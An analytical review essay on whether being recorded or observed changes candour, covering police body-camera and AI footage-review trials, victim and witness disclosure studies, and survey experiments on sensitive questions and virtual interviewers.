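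Some departments may have had little to improve. The criminologist Michael White has argued that cameras should help troubled departments most, because a well-run one has few bad encounters to prevent. Consistent with his argument, complaints fell by 37.9% in five places with a recent scandal or official intervention and by 9.8% elsewhere, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.086). The gap was smaller for use of force. In *Monitoring Technology*, Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2021) report an experiment in Brazil in which officers sent out with cameras used force 61.2% less. The effect was larger in areas where police had used more force before.

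Low numbers also make effects harder to detect. In a trial with 149 officers in Spokane, the estimated change in use of force was −22%, but the interval ran from −61% to +55%. Results this imprecise will differ between cities even if cameras have the same effect everywhere. Some of the disagreement that researchers have tried to explain through policy and culture may be due to chance.

The last explanation is that almost nobody watches the footage. *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?* (Watts, del Pozo and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that departments and outsiders together review 5% or less of it. Phoenix officers uploaded more than 483,000 hours in 2020. Watching all of it would take about 275 people working full-time, at 1,760 hours a year each. An officer who learns from experience that footage is rarely watched may stop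 thinking about the camera.

The Campbell review can't test this explanation, because its studies compared officers with and without cameras, and none randomly varied how much of the footage supervisors watched.

### What a fall in complaints means

The fall in complaints is the most reliable result of the camera trials and one of the hardest to interpret. Suppose officers in a city treat 50 people rudely each month and one in five complains, making ten complaints. After the cameras arrive, there are eight. The department's statistics would be the same whether officers were now rude to only 40 people, a fifth of whom still complained, or were still rude to 50, of whom only 16% complained.

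People have several reasons to complain less when they are recorded, even if officers treat them the same way. They may worry that the video will make their own behaviour look bad, or that what upset them will look minor on screen. Some drop a complaint after the police show them the footage. This is an improvement if the complaint was unfounded, but it is a chilling effect if someone was treated badly and gave up because the video started too late, even though it counts as a success in the trials.

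Cameras can also encourage complaints, because without footage investigators often have only the officer's word against the complainant's. Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues (2021) studied Chicago, which introduced cameras district by district, in *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*. They found that with cameras, investigators dismissed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and more officers faced discipline. This gave people with a genuine grievance more reason to complain, which would raise the number of complaints, so the fall in complaints during the trials may understate how much officers improved. Nobody knows whether this effect outweighs the reluctance to complain.

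Many people also don't notice the camera. In three studies that asked members of the public about it, most did not remember whether the officer had worn one. People who didn't notice the camera can't have held back because of it, unless they learned about the footage later. This makes it somewhat more likely that the explanation is better behaviour by officers.

A researcher could settle it by watching how officers in both groups treat people. In an ordinary camera trial, this requires sending observers along, because officers without cameras produce no footage.

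### Software that reviews every recording

Trials of automated review avoid this problem because every officer in them wears a camera. The main product tested is Truleo, which transcribes the audio after a shift and searches the transcript for language such as insults, threats and explanations.

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports two preregistered trials, one at the police department in Aurora, Colorado, and one at the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. In Aurora, which was under a court-supervised reform agreement, officers had significantly fewer encounters that the software rated as substandard. In Richland County, which had no such outside oversight, deputies had more encounters that it rated as highly professional.

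The sizes of these effects come from an executive summary that circulated before publication. Profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The newspaper describes a fall among the officers studied, not a difference between those with and without the software, so the figure may overstate the software's effect. In Richland County, highly professional behaviour "nearly doubled" among the deputies whose videos the software monitored, according to the summary as quoted in NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). A press release posted by the Stirm Group reports an 82% rise in a trial of 180 deputies.

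Adams and his colleagues attribute the different results to the different settings. Cameras can reduce bad encounters in a department that has many of them, but can only add good encounters in a department that has few bad ones. This explanation is plausible, but Aurora and Richland County differ in many other ways, and two agencies are too few to tell which difference mattered.

Michael White, Aili Malm and colleagues ran smaller six-month trials in Arizona in 2024, with 35 officers in Apache Junction and 55 in Casa Grande. Officers in the treatment group and their sergeants could see how Truleo had rated the officers. The researchers report in *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* that treatment officers in both departments were more likely to receive high ratings, but the difference was not significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction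 and in some analyses that combined the two departments.

Some of the combined results for force lose statistical significance, depending on how one corrects for multiple tests. The researchers compared the groups on at least six measures, including complaints, stops, arrests and citations, in two departments, which makes at least twelve tests. If the software had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result in twelve tests would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Researchers therefore require stronger evidence from each test when they run many. With 90 officers, the trials could also easily have missed a real effect, so they don't contradict the findings from Aurora and Richland County.

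In Arizona the software rated both groups, but control officers and their sergeants could not open the ratings. The trials therefore compared officers who received feedback with officers who did not. Watts and colleagues explain that Casa Grande's system also emailed praise to officers in both groups, because the department could only switch the emails on or off for everyone. Control officers who received these emails got some feedback and knew that software was rating them too.

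### Playing to the score

The main outcome in all four trials was a rating produced by Truleo's own software. An encounter counts as highly professional if the officer says at least 25 words before taking official action, does not threaten or use force, and does not use impolite language. It counts as substandard if the officer uses impolite language and a supervisor confirms that this violated the department's rules or expectations. All other encounters count as standard.

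Anyone can learn these rules, and some officers told the researchers that they were deliberately acting to satisfy them, according to NHPR. Adams wondered how much this matters if officers do what the department wants without "a true change of heart". It may not matter much to the driver, who hears the reason for the stop even if the officer gives it to earn a better rating.

Officers who could see their ratings had both a reason and a way to raise them, even if nothing else about their work changed, so higher ratings are weak evidence that officers treated people better. The rating can also understate good work, because an officer who has to use force to stop a stabbing can't receive the top rating. The substandard rating depends on supervisors, who may be strict or forgiving. Independent reviewers could check whether people received better treatment by watching a sample of videos without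 knowing which group each officer belonged to.

### Does review matter more than recording?

The trials of automated review give some reason to think so. Officers in Aurora and Richland County behaved differently once software reviewed their footage, although the cameras were the same. The cost-of-candour illustration predicts this kind of jump when the chance of review rises from near zero to near certainty. Truleo's co-founder told NHPR that the product works best where officers know about it and can see how it assesses them. Seattle's department, by contrast, tried the product without telling the police union, which learned of it from the press and accused the department of spying.

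But the camera trials mostly counted uses of force and complaints, while the clearest results from trials of automated review concern language. The only result on whether automated review reduces force comes from Arizona, and it is uncertain. Nobody has shown that review reduces force more than recording does.

The difference between language and force may arise because a department is much more likely to pull footage of a shooting or a broken arm than of a routine traffic stop. Officers could therefore expect serious incidents to be reviewed before the software arrived, even if only 5% of all footage was ever watched. Automated review most increases the chance that footage of everyday encounters is checked, such as when an officer swears at someone and nobody complains. If this explanation is right, automated review should change officers' language more than their use of force, which fits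 the results so far.

The trials also combined review with feedback. Officers saw their own ratings, sergeants could send praise, and many people try harder when someone notices good work. To separate the effects of review and feedback, a department could tell one group of officers that software reviews all their footage but give them no feedback, and tell a second group the same thing but also show them their ratings. If both groups improved equally, knowing about the review would be enough to produce the improvement.

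It is also unclear how long the effects last, because the Aurora and Arizona trials ran for six months. Aurora let its contract with Truleo expire despite the favourable results.

### What officers leave out

These trials measured officers' conduct, which is only loosely related to their candour. An officer who stops swearing at drivers is more civil, but she may also be hiding what she thinks of them. The trials did not test whether officers with cameras were less willing to admit a mistake, or to tell a colleague at the scene that an arrest was a bad idea.

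The trials' closest measure of guardedness is how much optional work officers do. In the five randomised trials that measured it, activity that officers started themselves changed by an average of only 0.1%, although some police leaders had feared that officers with cameras would avoid optional encounters so that they couldn't be criticised for them. Results varied between cities, though. CrimeSolutions reports that officers with cameras in Milwaukee stopped fewer people but made more foot patrols, and those in Phoenix started fewer contacts.

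Headley, Baker and Kang (2025), as summarised by Georgetown University's *Technology & Justice*, found no significant overall change in arrests of white people after police began using body cameras, but fewer arrests of Black people, especially for alcohol-related offences, where officers have a lot of discretion. Officers may have avoided arrests that would have been hard to defend on video.

The best evidence on what officers were willing to report comes from New York, where officers must file a report when they stop someone. Officers with cameras filed 38.8% more of these reports, and reviewers judged the reported stops unlawful more often. The officers may have made more stops, with more of them unlawful, or they may have started reporting questionable stops they used to leave out, because a video now existed. If the second explanation is right, cameras made officers more candid about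 their own conduct, at least where footage could expose an omission.

Researchers who used AI to analyse thousands of recordings from New York officers found many stops that were missing from the official files, according to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (2026). The officers left out these stops even though their own cameras had captured them, perhaps because they expected nobody to watch the footage. Review can uncover a missing stop, but it can't show whether the reason an officer gave for a stop was the real one. Truleo's rating counts 25 polite words whether or not the officer gave the real reason.

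## What victims and witnesses tell officers who wear cameras

Victims and witnesses can usually refuse to talk to the police, so officers may learn less if a camera worries them. American police organisations disagree about whether officers should need a victim's consent to record, according to Davis and Johnson's *Do Body Cameras Affect the Quality of Victim-Police Interactions in Field Interviews?* The Police Executive Research Forum wants officers to get a crime victim's consent before recording an interview. The International Association of Chiefs of Police doesn't require consent, but would let officers stop recording in sensitive situations, such as a conversation with a victim of sexual assault.

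Studies of victims and witnesses come closer to measuring candour than the trials of officers' conduct do, because they look at what people told the police or felt able to tell them.

### Seven versions of one interview

*Do body-worn cameras reduce eyewitness cooperation with the police?* (Hamm, D'Annunzio and colleagues, 2019) describes the most detailed experiment, which took place online. The researchers showed 508 American adults a 16-second clip, filmed through the front window of a house, of a young man peering into a parked car and trying its door. In a second clip, a police officer standing just inside the same house asked whether they had seen anything suspicious. Participants typed their answers, and the researchers counted the words and the separate details about the suspect, his behaviour and the setting.

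Each participant watched one of seven versions of the officer's clip, assigned at random. The versions differed only in what the officer did with his camera and what he said about it.

| What the officer did | People | Comfort answering (out of 7) | Words | Suspect details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wore no camera | 83 | 5.63 | 24.1 | 2.19 |
| Wore a recording camera and did not mention it | 69 | 5.94 | 26.5 | 2.52 |
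| Said, citing policy, that the camera was off | 76 | 5.87 | 24.1 | 1.97 |
| Said, citing policy, that the camera was on | 67 | 5.90 | 30.5 | 3.01 |
| Turned the camera off without saying why | 74 | 5.57 | 23.3 | 2.23 |
| Turned the camera on without saying why | 64 | 6.33 | 26.4 | 2.41 |
| Said, citing policy, that it was on, and that outsiders could request the video | 75 | 5.84 | 25.5 | 1.87 |

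Participants who saw a recording camera wrote 27.2 words on average and rated their comfort at 5.99, compared with 23.9 words and 5.69 for the rest. Both differences are statistically significant, but recording accounts for only about 1% of the variation in either measure.

It is also unclear why recording would have had this effect. When the officer wore a camera and didn't mention it, only 7% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed it. Across the experiment, people who believed the camera was recording wrote 25.8 words on average, and everyone else wrote 26.1. The longer answers may therefore have come from something else in the officer's statements, or from chance.

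Recording also did not make participants more accurate. Hamm and colleagues showed them six photographs, one after another, none of which showed the man at the car. Of those who had seen a recording camera, 62% correctly picked nobody, compared with 64% of the others.

### A warning about who could see the video

In two of the versions, the officer said that his camera was on and cited department policy. The only difference was that in one he also warned that the video would be subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so the department would generally have to provide it to anyone who asked. With the warning, participants wrote 25.5 words instead of 30.5 and gave 1.87 details about the suspect instead of 3.01, a fall of 38%.

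Their reported comfort barely changed, from 5.90 to 5.84, so a study that measured only comfort would have missed the change in what they wrote.

The evidence for the fall in suspect details is stronger than the evidence for the fall in words. Hamm and colleagues call both significant, but their table does not mark the fall in words as significant. Given the group sizes and how much the answers varied, a gap of five words would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the gap in suspect details about one time in a thousand. However, seven groups and eleven measures allow 231 comparisons between pairs of groups, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. With that many, at least one result this unlikely would arise by chance roughly a fifth of the time.

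The gap probably also overstates the warning's effect. Of all seven groups, the one that heard only that the camera was on happened to give the most details about the suspect, and the one that heard the warning gave the fewest. The three groups that saw a recording camera without hearing the warning averaged 2.65 details. Compared with that average, the warning reduced the number of details by about 0.8 instead of 1.1.

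The number of suspect details fell by more than a third, but the number of words fell by only a sixth. If the effect is real, witnesses seem to still cooperate but would rather not be the person who described the suspect. But the warning also made the officer's speech longer and more legalistic, which may have distracted people or put them off. Hamm and colleagues did not test an equally long statement about something harmless. Participants who heard the warning wrote about as much as those who saw no camera, so the experiment does not show that recording with a warning is worse than not recording.

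The imaginary setting limits all these results. Nobody filmed the participants, and they knew that the man at the car would never find out what they had typed. A real witness who lives on the same street as the suspect has much more to lose, but might be too frightened to take in a sentence about freedom of information. Most participants also trusted the police, and the crime was minor. Typed answers are also a record, so the experiment compares a written record with the prospect of a video.

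### Real victims who did not notice

Davis and Johnson studied real encounters in Prince George's County, Maryland, from the summer of 2018. They paired fourteen police squads, two in each of seven districts, and randomly chose one squad in each pair to wear cameras. Officers in four of the seven camera squads followed the usual practice of recording victims, mostly without telling them. The researchers had officers in the other three retrained to tell people about the recording and to stop recording if anyone objected.

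The researchers tried to reach 1,237 victims by text message or phone, and 451 answered a survey about the encounter, rating several statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement | No camera | Camera, usual practice | Camera, officers told to announce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt comfortable talking to the officer | 4.47 | 4.27 | 4.52 |
| I felt able to talk freely about the incident | 4.43 | 4.41 | 4.48 |
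| I was able to relate my story in detail | 4.25 | 4.40 | 4.47 |

None of these differences is significant. Two researchers also rode along with the camera squads for 32 shifts and watched 321 encounters. Nobody objected to the camera. The researchers saw no reaction to it in 98% of encounters with the squads that were supposed to announce it, and in 100% of encounters with the other camera squads.

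Davis and Johnson's data give little support to their conclusion that police don't need to ask for victims' consent, because hardly any victims knew about the camera. Officers in the squads that were supposed to announce it did so to only about one victim in four, even after two reminders from their sergeants. In the survey, 9% of victims who dealt with those squads said the officer had been recording them, compared with 10% for the other camera squads and 9% for the squads without cameras.

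Because officers told so few people about the camera, the study could easily have missed an effect. Suppose hearing about the camera lowers a victim's comfort by 0.4 points. If officers tell one victim in four, the group's average falls by only 0.1 points, which is too little to detect with about 130 people in a group. Davis and Johnson also compared victims who thought there was a camera with those who did not, and found no difference in their ratings. But as many people thought there was a camera when there was none as when there was one, so this comparison mostly groups people by their guesses.

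The lack of objections is also weak evidence, because a victim who is uneasy about the camera can leave something out without asking the officer to turn it off. An observer who doesn't know what happened to her can't tell that anything is missing.

The study shows that people with a crime to report rarely notice the officer's camera. An Urban Institute trial also found poor recall of cameras. According to Justice Roundtable's *How Body Cameras Affect Community Members’ Perceptions of Police* (2017), people often misremembered whether the officer had worn a camera, but were more satisfied with the encounter when the officer wore one. Davis and Johnson add that a camera alone improved only two of fifteen ratings, and only slightly.

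According to CrimeSolutions, traffic officers in an experiment in Eskişehir, Turkey, wore cameras during some periods and, when they did, had to point the camera out to each driver and say that it would record the encounter. Students surveyed 624 drivers straight after their stops, at least 50 feet away from the police. Drivers stopped by officers with cameras were more willing to help the police and thought the officer had treated them more fairly. This is evidence that people who know about a camera are not necessarily put off by it. But the survey asked about drivers' attitudes, and a driver at a checkpoint seldom has anything sensitive to disclose.

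### Protection and exposure

The footage would most likely be used to settle a dispute between the driver and the officer, and it could help the driver. Some of Hamm and colleagues' results fit this idea. Participants felt most comfortable when the officer chose to turn his camera on and least comfortable when he turned it off without explanation. The researchers suggest that people saw turning it on as a sign of good character and turning it off as a sign that he did not want to be monitored.

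Victims of domestic violence have the same reason to want a record but a stronger reason to fear one. For *Police body-worn camera technologies in responses to domestic and family violence*, Iliadis, Harris and colleagues (2024) surveyed 119 Australian survivors, 37 of whom knew that police had used a camera at an incident. They also interviewed 14 women who had encountered a police camera. Survivors with first-hand experience strongly supported the cameras, averaging 5.9 out of 7, no different from the other survivors.

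In their written answers, 18 people said cameras made them feel safe. One woman's ex-partner was abusing her in Polish in front of the police so they would not understand. When she told them, an officer discreetly showed her the light on his camera, and a translation of the footage later became evidence. Another survivor, Melanie, said she was too anxious in court to remember the event properly, "so the camera remembers for you". Deborah wished police had filmed her account, because the report they wrote afterwards left out what she needed.

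Others described the camera as a reason to hold back. Twenty people raised privacy concerns, and eleven said that recording made their distress worse. One wrote that the camera makes a victim "reluctant to tell the whole story", because the perpetrator may see the video in court. This is guardedness in the strict sense. She feared that the perpetrator would watch the video, and did not object to the officer hearing her story or to a record existing.

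A victim has reason to fear being recorded. Davis and Johnson point out that when a case goes to court, American prosecutors must give the defence at least some of the relevant footage. They suggest that watching a victim's emotional interview may enrage an abuser far more than reading her statement. Some prosecutors have also used footage in place of a victim's testimony after she decided not to testify, so what she said that night can be used in a prosecution she no longer wants.

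The same person can want to be recorded for one reason and fear it for another. Charlotte, one of the women Iliadis and colleagues interviewed, said officers would probably not mistreat her while they were filming themselves. But she also said the footage "just captures me being dramatic" while her abuser, who had calmed down before the police arrived, looked friendly. The police then treated her as the aggressor.

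Not everyone in danger becomes guarded. Jessica did not know at the time that police were filming. She later said that knowing "wouldn't change what I would have said", though she thought they should have told her. She was in shock, and people in shock may not think about who will watch a video. She was also judging in hindsight how she would have behaved, which people do poorly.

These interviews can't show how common withholding is, because the survey reached people through two women's services organisations, more than half of the respondents lived in Queensland, and the interviewees volunteered. But the interviews suggest how opposite responses could cancel out in an average. A camera may reassure one victim that police will believe her and frighten another into not mentioning a threat.

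An officer may also keep the footage mainly to protect himself. Barlow (2022), in *How can you capture what is hidden?*, interviewed ten survivors of coercive control, a pattern of intimidation and restriction by a partner, and ran focus groups with 25 police staff from one force in southern England. Officers described the footage as a way of "covering their backs", especially when a victim did not want to prosecute. They said they often turned the camera on only for visible evidence, such as an injury or a wrecked room. One survivor, Sarah, had called the police because she thought her partner might kill her, and asked how anyone could see that on camera. Almost all the evidence of coercive control comes from what the victim says, so it matters more than usual whether she feels free to say it.

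### Informants who stopped talking

Witnesses who give police information about organised crime have more to fear than most people if others hear what they said. For *Body-Worn Cameras and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rowe, Pearson and Turner spent more than 1,200 hours with over 55 officers of one English force while it introduced cameras. Officers who dealt with criminal gangs told the researchers that people had stopped providing intelligence because the camera was on or because they thought it was.

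Davis and Johnson quote this study as having observed that encounters became "constrained and scripted", but Rowe and colleagues report this as how the officers felt. One officer announced before an encounter that he was "going to be a robot for the next three minutes". An informant may stop talking to an officer who sounds like that because the friendly chat has gone, even if she isn't worried about the footage. Officers who dislike being filmed also have a reason to blame the camera, and nobody counted how many tips they received before and after they began wearing one.

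Still, the result is plausible and does not contradict the findings from Maryland. The English cameras had a small screen on the front that showed people their own faces as they spoke, so these informants almost certainly noticed the recording. The people they were informing on might take revenge if they saw the footage.

Turning the camera off did not help in Hamm and colleagues' experiment. Participants who heard that the camera was off under department policy wrote no more than those who saw no camera, and gave slightly fewer details about the suspect. Promising witnesses that few people will see the video might work better, because the recording would still protect them against a dishonest officer without exposing them to the suspect. Police could test this by telling a random selection of witnesses that only a judge could release the video, telling the others that the defence would receive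 it, and comparing how much each group says about the suspect. Police would have to be able to keep the promise, which disclosure rules often prevent.

Researchers can rarely compare what someone says on the record with what the same person says off it. Rowe and colleagues were able to do so once, with an officer rather than a witness. When one of the researchers asked a traffic officer how he would write up a stop, he smiled, pointed to his running camera and recited sections of the traffic regulations. Later, with the camera off, he added that the car's condition and the driver's age had also played a part. What he said on camera was true, since the regulations were valid grounds for the stop.

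## Experiments on what people disclose when observed

An answer doesn't show what the person left out. Survey researchers have worked on this problem for decades because they need to know how many people take cocaine or have a criminal conviction, and many of those people would rather not say. In *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a 2007 review, the survey methodologists Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan concluded that misreporting on such topics is common and depends largely on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from someone else. These two motives resemble the pressure to conform and the fear of punishment in legal theories of chilling effects.

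Researchers usually detect this editing by randomly assigning people to different ways of answering. Suppose 6% of people admit to shoplifting when an interviewer asks them, and 9% admit it when they type the answer themselves. Both groups should contain about the same share of shoplifters, so some people in the first group probably hid their shoplifting. Researchers can also check answers against a urine test or a university transcript to see who misreported. Or they can compare direct answers with answers to a protected question, which conceals each person's answer but still lets researchers work out the total.

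### Taking the interviewer away

*Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Yan, 2016) lists seven comparisons between people who answered on their own and people who answered an interviewer. A ratio of 1.5 means that people who answered on their own reported 50% more.

| What people reported | How they answered on their own | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having smoked 100 cigarettes | Text message | Telephone interviewer | 1.08 |
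| Having a conviction | Postal form | Face-to-face interviewer | 1.16 |
| Having used marijuana | Automated telephone system | Telephone interviewer | 1.26 |
| Having used marijuana | Computer with headphones | Face-to-face interviewer | 1.48 |
| Same-gender sexual experience | Automated telephone system | Telephone interviewer | 1.56 |
| Having used cocaine | Computer with headphones | Face-to-face interviewer | 1.81 |
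| Number of sexual partners | Computer with headphones | Face-to-face interviewer | 1.93 |

Yan chose these as examples, so they don't show the typical effect. In their review, Tourangeau and Yan found a median ratio of 1.3 across seven studies of illegal drug use, which would raise a reported rate of 10% to 13%.

The cocaine figure and the higher marijuana figure come from Tourangeau and Smith's *Asking Sensitive Questions* (1996), an experiment with more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois. When people entered their own answers, the gap between the numbers of sexual partners reported by men and women also tended to shrink, which suggests more honest answers. Each new heterosexual partnership adds one to a man's total and one to a woman's, so the true averages should be similar. A large gap suggests that men are exaggerating, women are underreporting, or both.

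The same experiment showed how much people depend on hints about what is normal. When asked how many partners they had had in five years, people reported an average of 2.62 if the options ran from 0 to "5 and more", 3.12 if they could write any number, and 5.33 if the options went up to "100 and more". Part of this difference arose because nobody could report more than "5 and more" on the short list. But people also take a list that goes up to 100 as a sign that a high number won't shock anyone.

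Telling people outright that a behavior is common doesn't reliably make them more willing to report it. Yan cites studies in which researchers introduced a question by saying something like "almost everyone has probably committed vandalism at one time or another". Reports of vandalism rose by 71% in one study and 24% in another, but similar introductions to questions about shoplifting lowered reports by 23% and 4%.

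Replacing paper with a computer makes less difference than removing the interviewer. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) combined 460 comparisons from 48 samples, with about 125,000 participants who answered on their own, some on paper and some on a computer. People reported more sensitive behaviour on computers, by a ratio of 1.19 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.28). The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. The differences for delinquency (1.14) and for having been a victim of abuse or having planned or attempted suicide (1.07) could be due to chance.

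The advantage of computers was much larger when people answered alone (1.61) than in a room with other respondents (1.18). Both figures are predictions for American samples, adjusted for other features of the surveys, so they aren't directly comparable with the overall 1.19. One possible explanation for the difference is that a neighbour can read a screen as easily as a sheet of paper. In one of the experiments that Gnambs and Kaspar discuss, people thought the computer and the paper form were equally anonymous, but expected fewer people to see what they entered on the computer.

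The advantage also changed over time, falling from about 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rising to 1.19 in 2005. Gnambs and Kaspar suggest that it fell as computers lost their novelty and recovered when online surveys gained acceptance. If so, people's openness with a new technology is a poor predictor of how open they will be once they are used to it.

The effect seems to concern specific acts rather than how people describe themselves in general. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, a later set of meta-analyses by the same researchers, found a difference close to zero (0.01) between computer and paper on measures of social desirability, personality and psychological symptoms.

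Gnambs and Kaspar left out every survey that linked answers to identifiable people, because earlier studies suggested that computers increase disclosure only when people answer anonymously. Their review therefore does not cover people in the position of a logged-in chatbot user or an employee on a company account. Nanes and Haim, in *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics*, likewise argue that people are often willing to reveal an answer but unwilling to attach their identity to it. They found that people were substantially more willing to answer sensitive questions when they could enter the answers on a tablet themselves instead of telling an interviewer.

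Both groups in these experiments also leave a record, since an interviewer writes down what she hears and a computer stores what someone types. The experiments therefore measure how a listener affects disclosure, and give little evidence about the effect of recording. Some AI interviewers now keep the audio of the whole conversation, which *Mic Drop or Data Flop* (2025) recommends as a way to check quality. To isolate the effect of keeping audio, researchers would have to use the same interviewer for everyone and tell only some respondents that their voice is being kept.

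### Are the extra admissions true?

Most of these studies assume that the group that admits more is more honest, and checks against records and tests mostly support this assumption. Self-reported smoking rates have been up to 9 percentage points lower than the rates found by biological tests. In studies of people whose drug use had been confirmed by clinical tests, between 30% and 70% underreported it. Gnambs and Kaspar describe an experiment that compared students' answers with university records and found that students hid bad grades less often in an online survey than on the telephone. In another study, people's reports of risky sex predicted their infections better when they answered a computer than when they answered an interviewer.

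Anonymity can also make people less accurate. Gnambs and Kaspar cite research by Lelkes and colleagues in which anonymous respondents reported more undesirable behaviour, but less accurately. A likely reason is that people take less care over answers they can't be held accountable for. A study that counted only admissions would show the increase in disclosure but not the loss of accuracy. An AI company that removed testers' names from fault reports might receive more reports of embarrassing faults, but also more reports of faults that nobody can reproduce.

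Trust may matter more than the technology. *Testing the validity of national drug surveys* compared a government household survey about crime in England and Wales, in which people entered their answers on a computer, with a study that has followed the same families for decades. Participants in the long-running study were more than twice as likely to report illegal drug use, a gap of over 20 percentage points. They did not report more smoking, which suggests that the two samples were similar in at least one relevant habit. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and the crime survey's subject may have discouraged them from admitting drug use. Participants in the long-running study were candid even though its researchers needed to be able to identify them to contact them again. They trusted the study's confidentiality rules and, according to earlier interviews, considered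 themselves part of its team.

### Talking to a machine

In the survey experiments, replacing the interviewer with a form also removes any nods, sympathy or follow-up questions. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) kept these constant and changed only what people believed about who was listening.

The researchers recruited participants through Craigslist to talk to an animated woman on a screen. She asked about their background, sleep and mood, and responded with nods and phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that". The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled her, and others that she was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. Regardless of what the researchers told participants, software ran some of the interviews and a hidden person ran the rest. Participants then filled in questionnaires that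 measured how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement and how flatteringly they described themselves.

| What participants believed | Fear of being judged | Flattering self-description |
|---|---|---|
| A computer was in control | 16.54 | 56.29 |
| A person was in control | 18.61 | 59.76 |

The difference in fear is statistically significant (p = 0.03), and the difference in self-description is right at the threshold of significance. Who was really in control had no effect on either measure. People responded to what they believed about the observer, as one would expect if recording affects behaviour only through belief. One participant who thought people were listening said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

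Gratch and colleagues report a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but their own averages and test statistic imply only about 0.39. Of the 239 people they recruited, they excluded 21 because the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed, and apparently another 64 because they gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. The remaining participants had accepted what they were told about who controlled the interviewer, so the two groups may differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have prevented. Gratch and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured how inclined people felt to disclose and had no objective measure of what people disclosed.

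Both groups also knew that the system was capturing their voice and image. The experiment compares a machine with a person who listens live, so it can't show how people respond to a recording that someone might review later. In an older survey method, the interviewer reads out a question, and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet and seals it in an envelope. According to Gratch and colleagues, people answer more honestly this way, even though they know that someone will eventually read the sheet. If a chat log is like the sealed sheet, people may tell a chatbot things they would not say to a reviewer's face, even though the reviewer can read them later.

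Soldiers have a more serious reason to hold back, because reporting psychological symptoms can affect their careers. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) studied members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. Each soldier answered questions about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder on the official army form, on a form with a code instead of a name, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer like the one in the earlier experiment. The researchers recorded the conversation on video but promised that nobody would watch it live and that the recording would stay within the research team.

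The 24 soldiers with complete data reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the coded form and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. The virtual interview left the most detailed record, but use of the recording was limited and the interviewer was sympathetic. The result is hard to explain by anonymity alone, because a soldier is far easier to identify from a video than from a code number on a form.

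The result also comes from just 24 people, and the interviewer worded the questions differently. "Can you tell me about any bad dreams you've had" comes close to implying that there were some, and Yan lists this kind of wording as a standard way to get more people to admit a behaviour. Lucas and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 126 soldiers and veterans, using identical wording on the coded form and in the interview. The gap shrank to 1.21 symptoms against 1.05, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

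Among participants with low scores on a separate written checklist, the gap was clear (0.53 against 0.17). Lucas and colleagues suggest that the interviewer might detect people whom written tests miss. But some people score low on a written test partly by chance, and they will tend to report more the next time anyone asks. Everyone also filled in the coded form before the interview, which gave them time to think about the questions.

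Researchers have mostly asked whether people like the latest AI interviewers, which hold real conversations. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) said they were at least as comfortable discussing finances, crime and violence with an AI caller as with a human one. Nobody in the first round and only six people in the second said they were more comfortable with the AI. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who knew they were talking to an AI rated it above the midpoint for friendliness, clarity and impartiality, and judged the interview broadly comparable to a conventional survey. These results suggest that people accept AI interviewers and that many see little difference between them and human ones. But in the online witness experiment, a warning about who could obtain the video changed what people wrote while barely changing how comfortable they felt, so comfort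 ratings are a poor substitute for counting what people disclose.

A machine that seems more human may also lose some of its advantage. *Mic Drop or Data Flop* cites work by Rhim and colleagues in which people disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot but also gave slightly more answers that made them look good. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which this tendency grew over time among patients who talked to a virtual human and shrank among those who used a text-based system. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, describe the evidence as mixed. People may share more with a humanlike system than with other people, but it can also make them uncomfortable and inhibited. In one experiment, a virtual job interviewer caused as much shame as a human one.

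People who open up because they believe no human is judging them may be right only during the conversation. Register and colleagues point out that the system's maker may have access to what users said. If a company then tells users that its staff read some chats, they lose the belief that made them candid.

### Promises that alarm and machines that catch lies

A company could try to prevent this with a strong promise of confidentiality, but the promise can also worry people. Someone who reads three paragraphs about encryption and sealed files before a survey on shopping habits may wonder what the survey will ask. In experiments by the survey researcher Eleanor Singer and her colleagues, people who received a more elaborate assurance expected more sensitive questions and were less willing to take part. When the questions are sensitive, assurances tend to help a little.

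Singer's experiments measured willingness to take part, which can distort results even if every participant is candid. Suppose a fifth of a company's testers have a serious complaint, and a long legal notice puts off half of them but only a tenth of the others. Out of 100 testers, 10 with a complaint and 72 without one would respond, so the complaint rate would appear to be about 12% instead of 20%. *Privacy, Sensitive Questions, and Informed Consent* makes the general point that asking for consent can affect both who responds and how accurately they answer.

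In "bogus pipeline" experiments, researchers falsely tell participants that a lie detector, saliva test or similar method will check their answers. This sometimes makes participants admit more, which complicates the idea that privacy produces candour.

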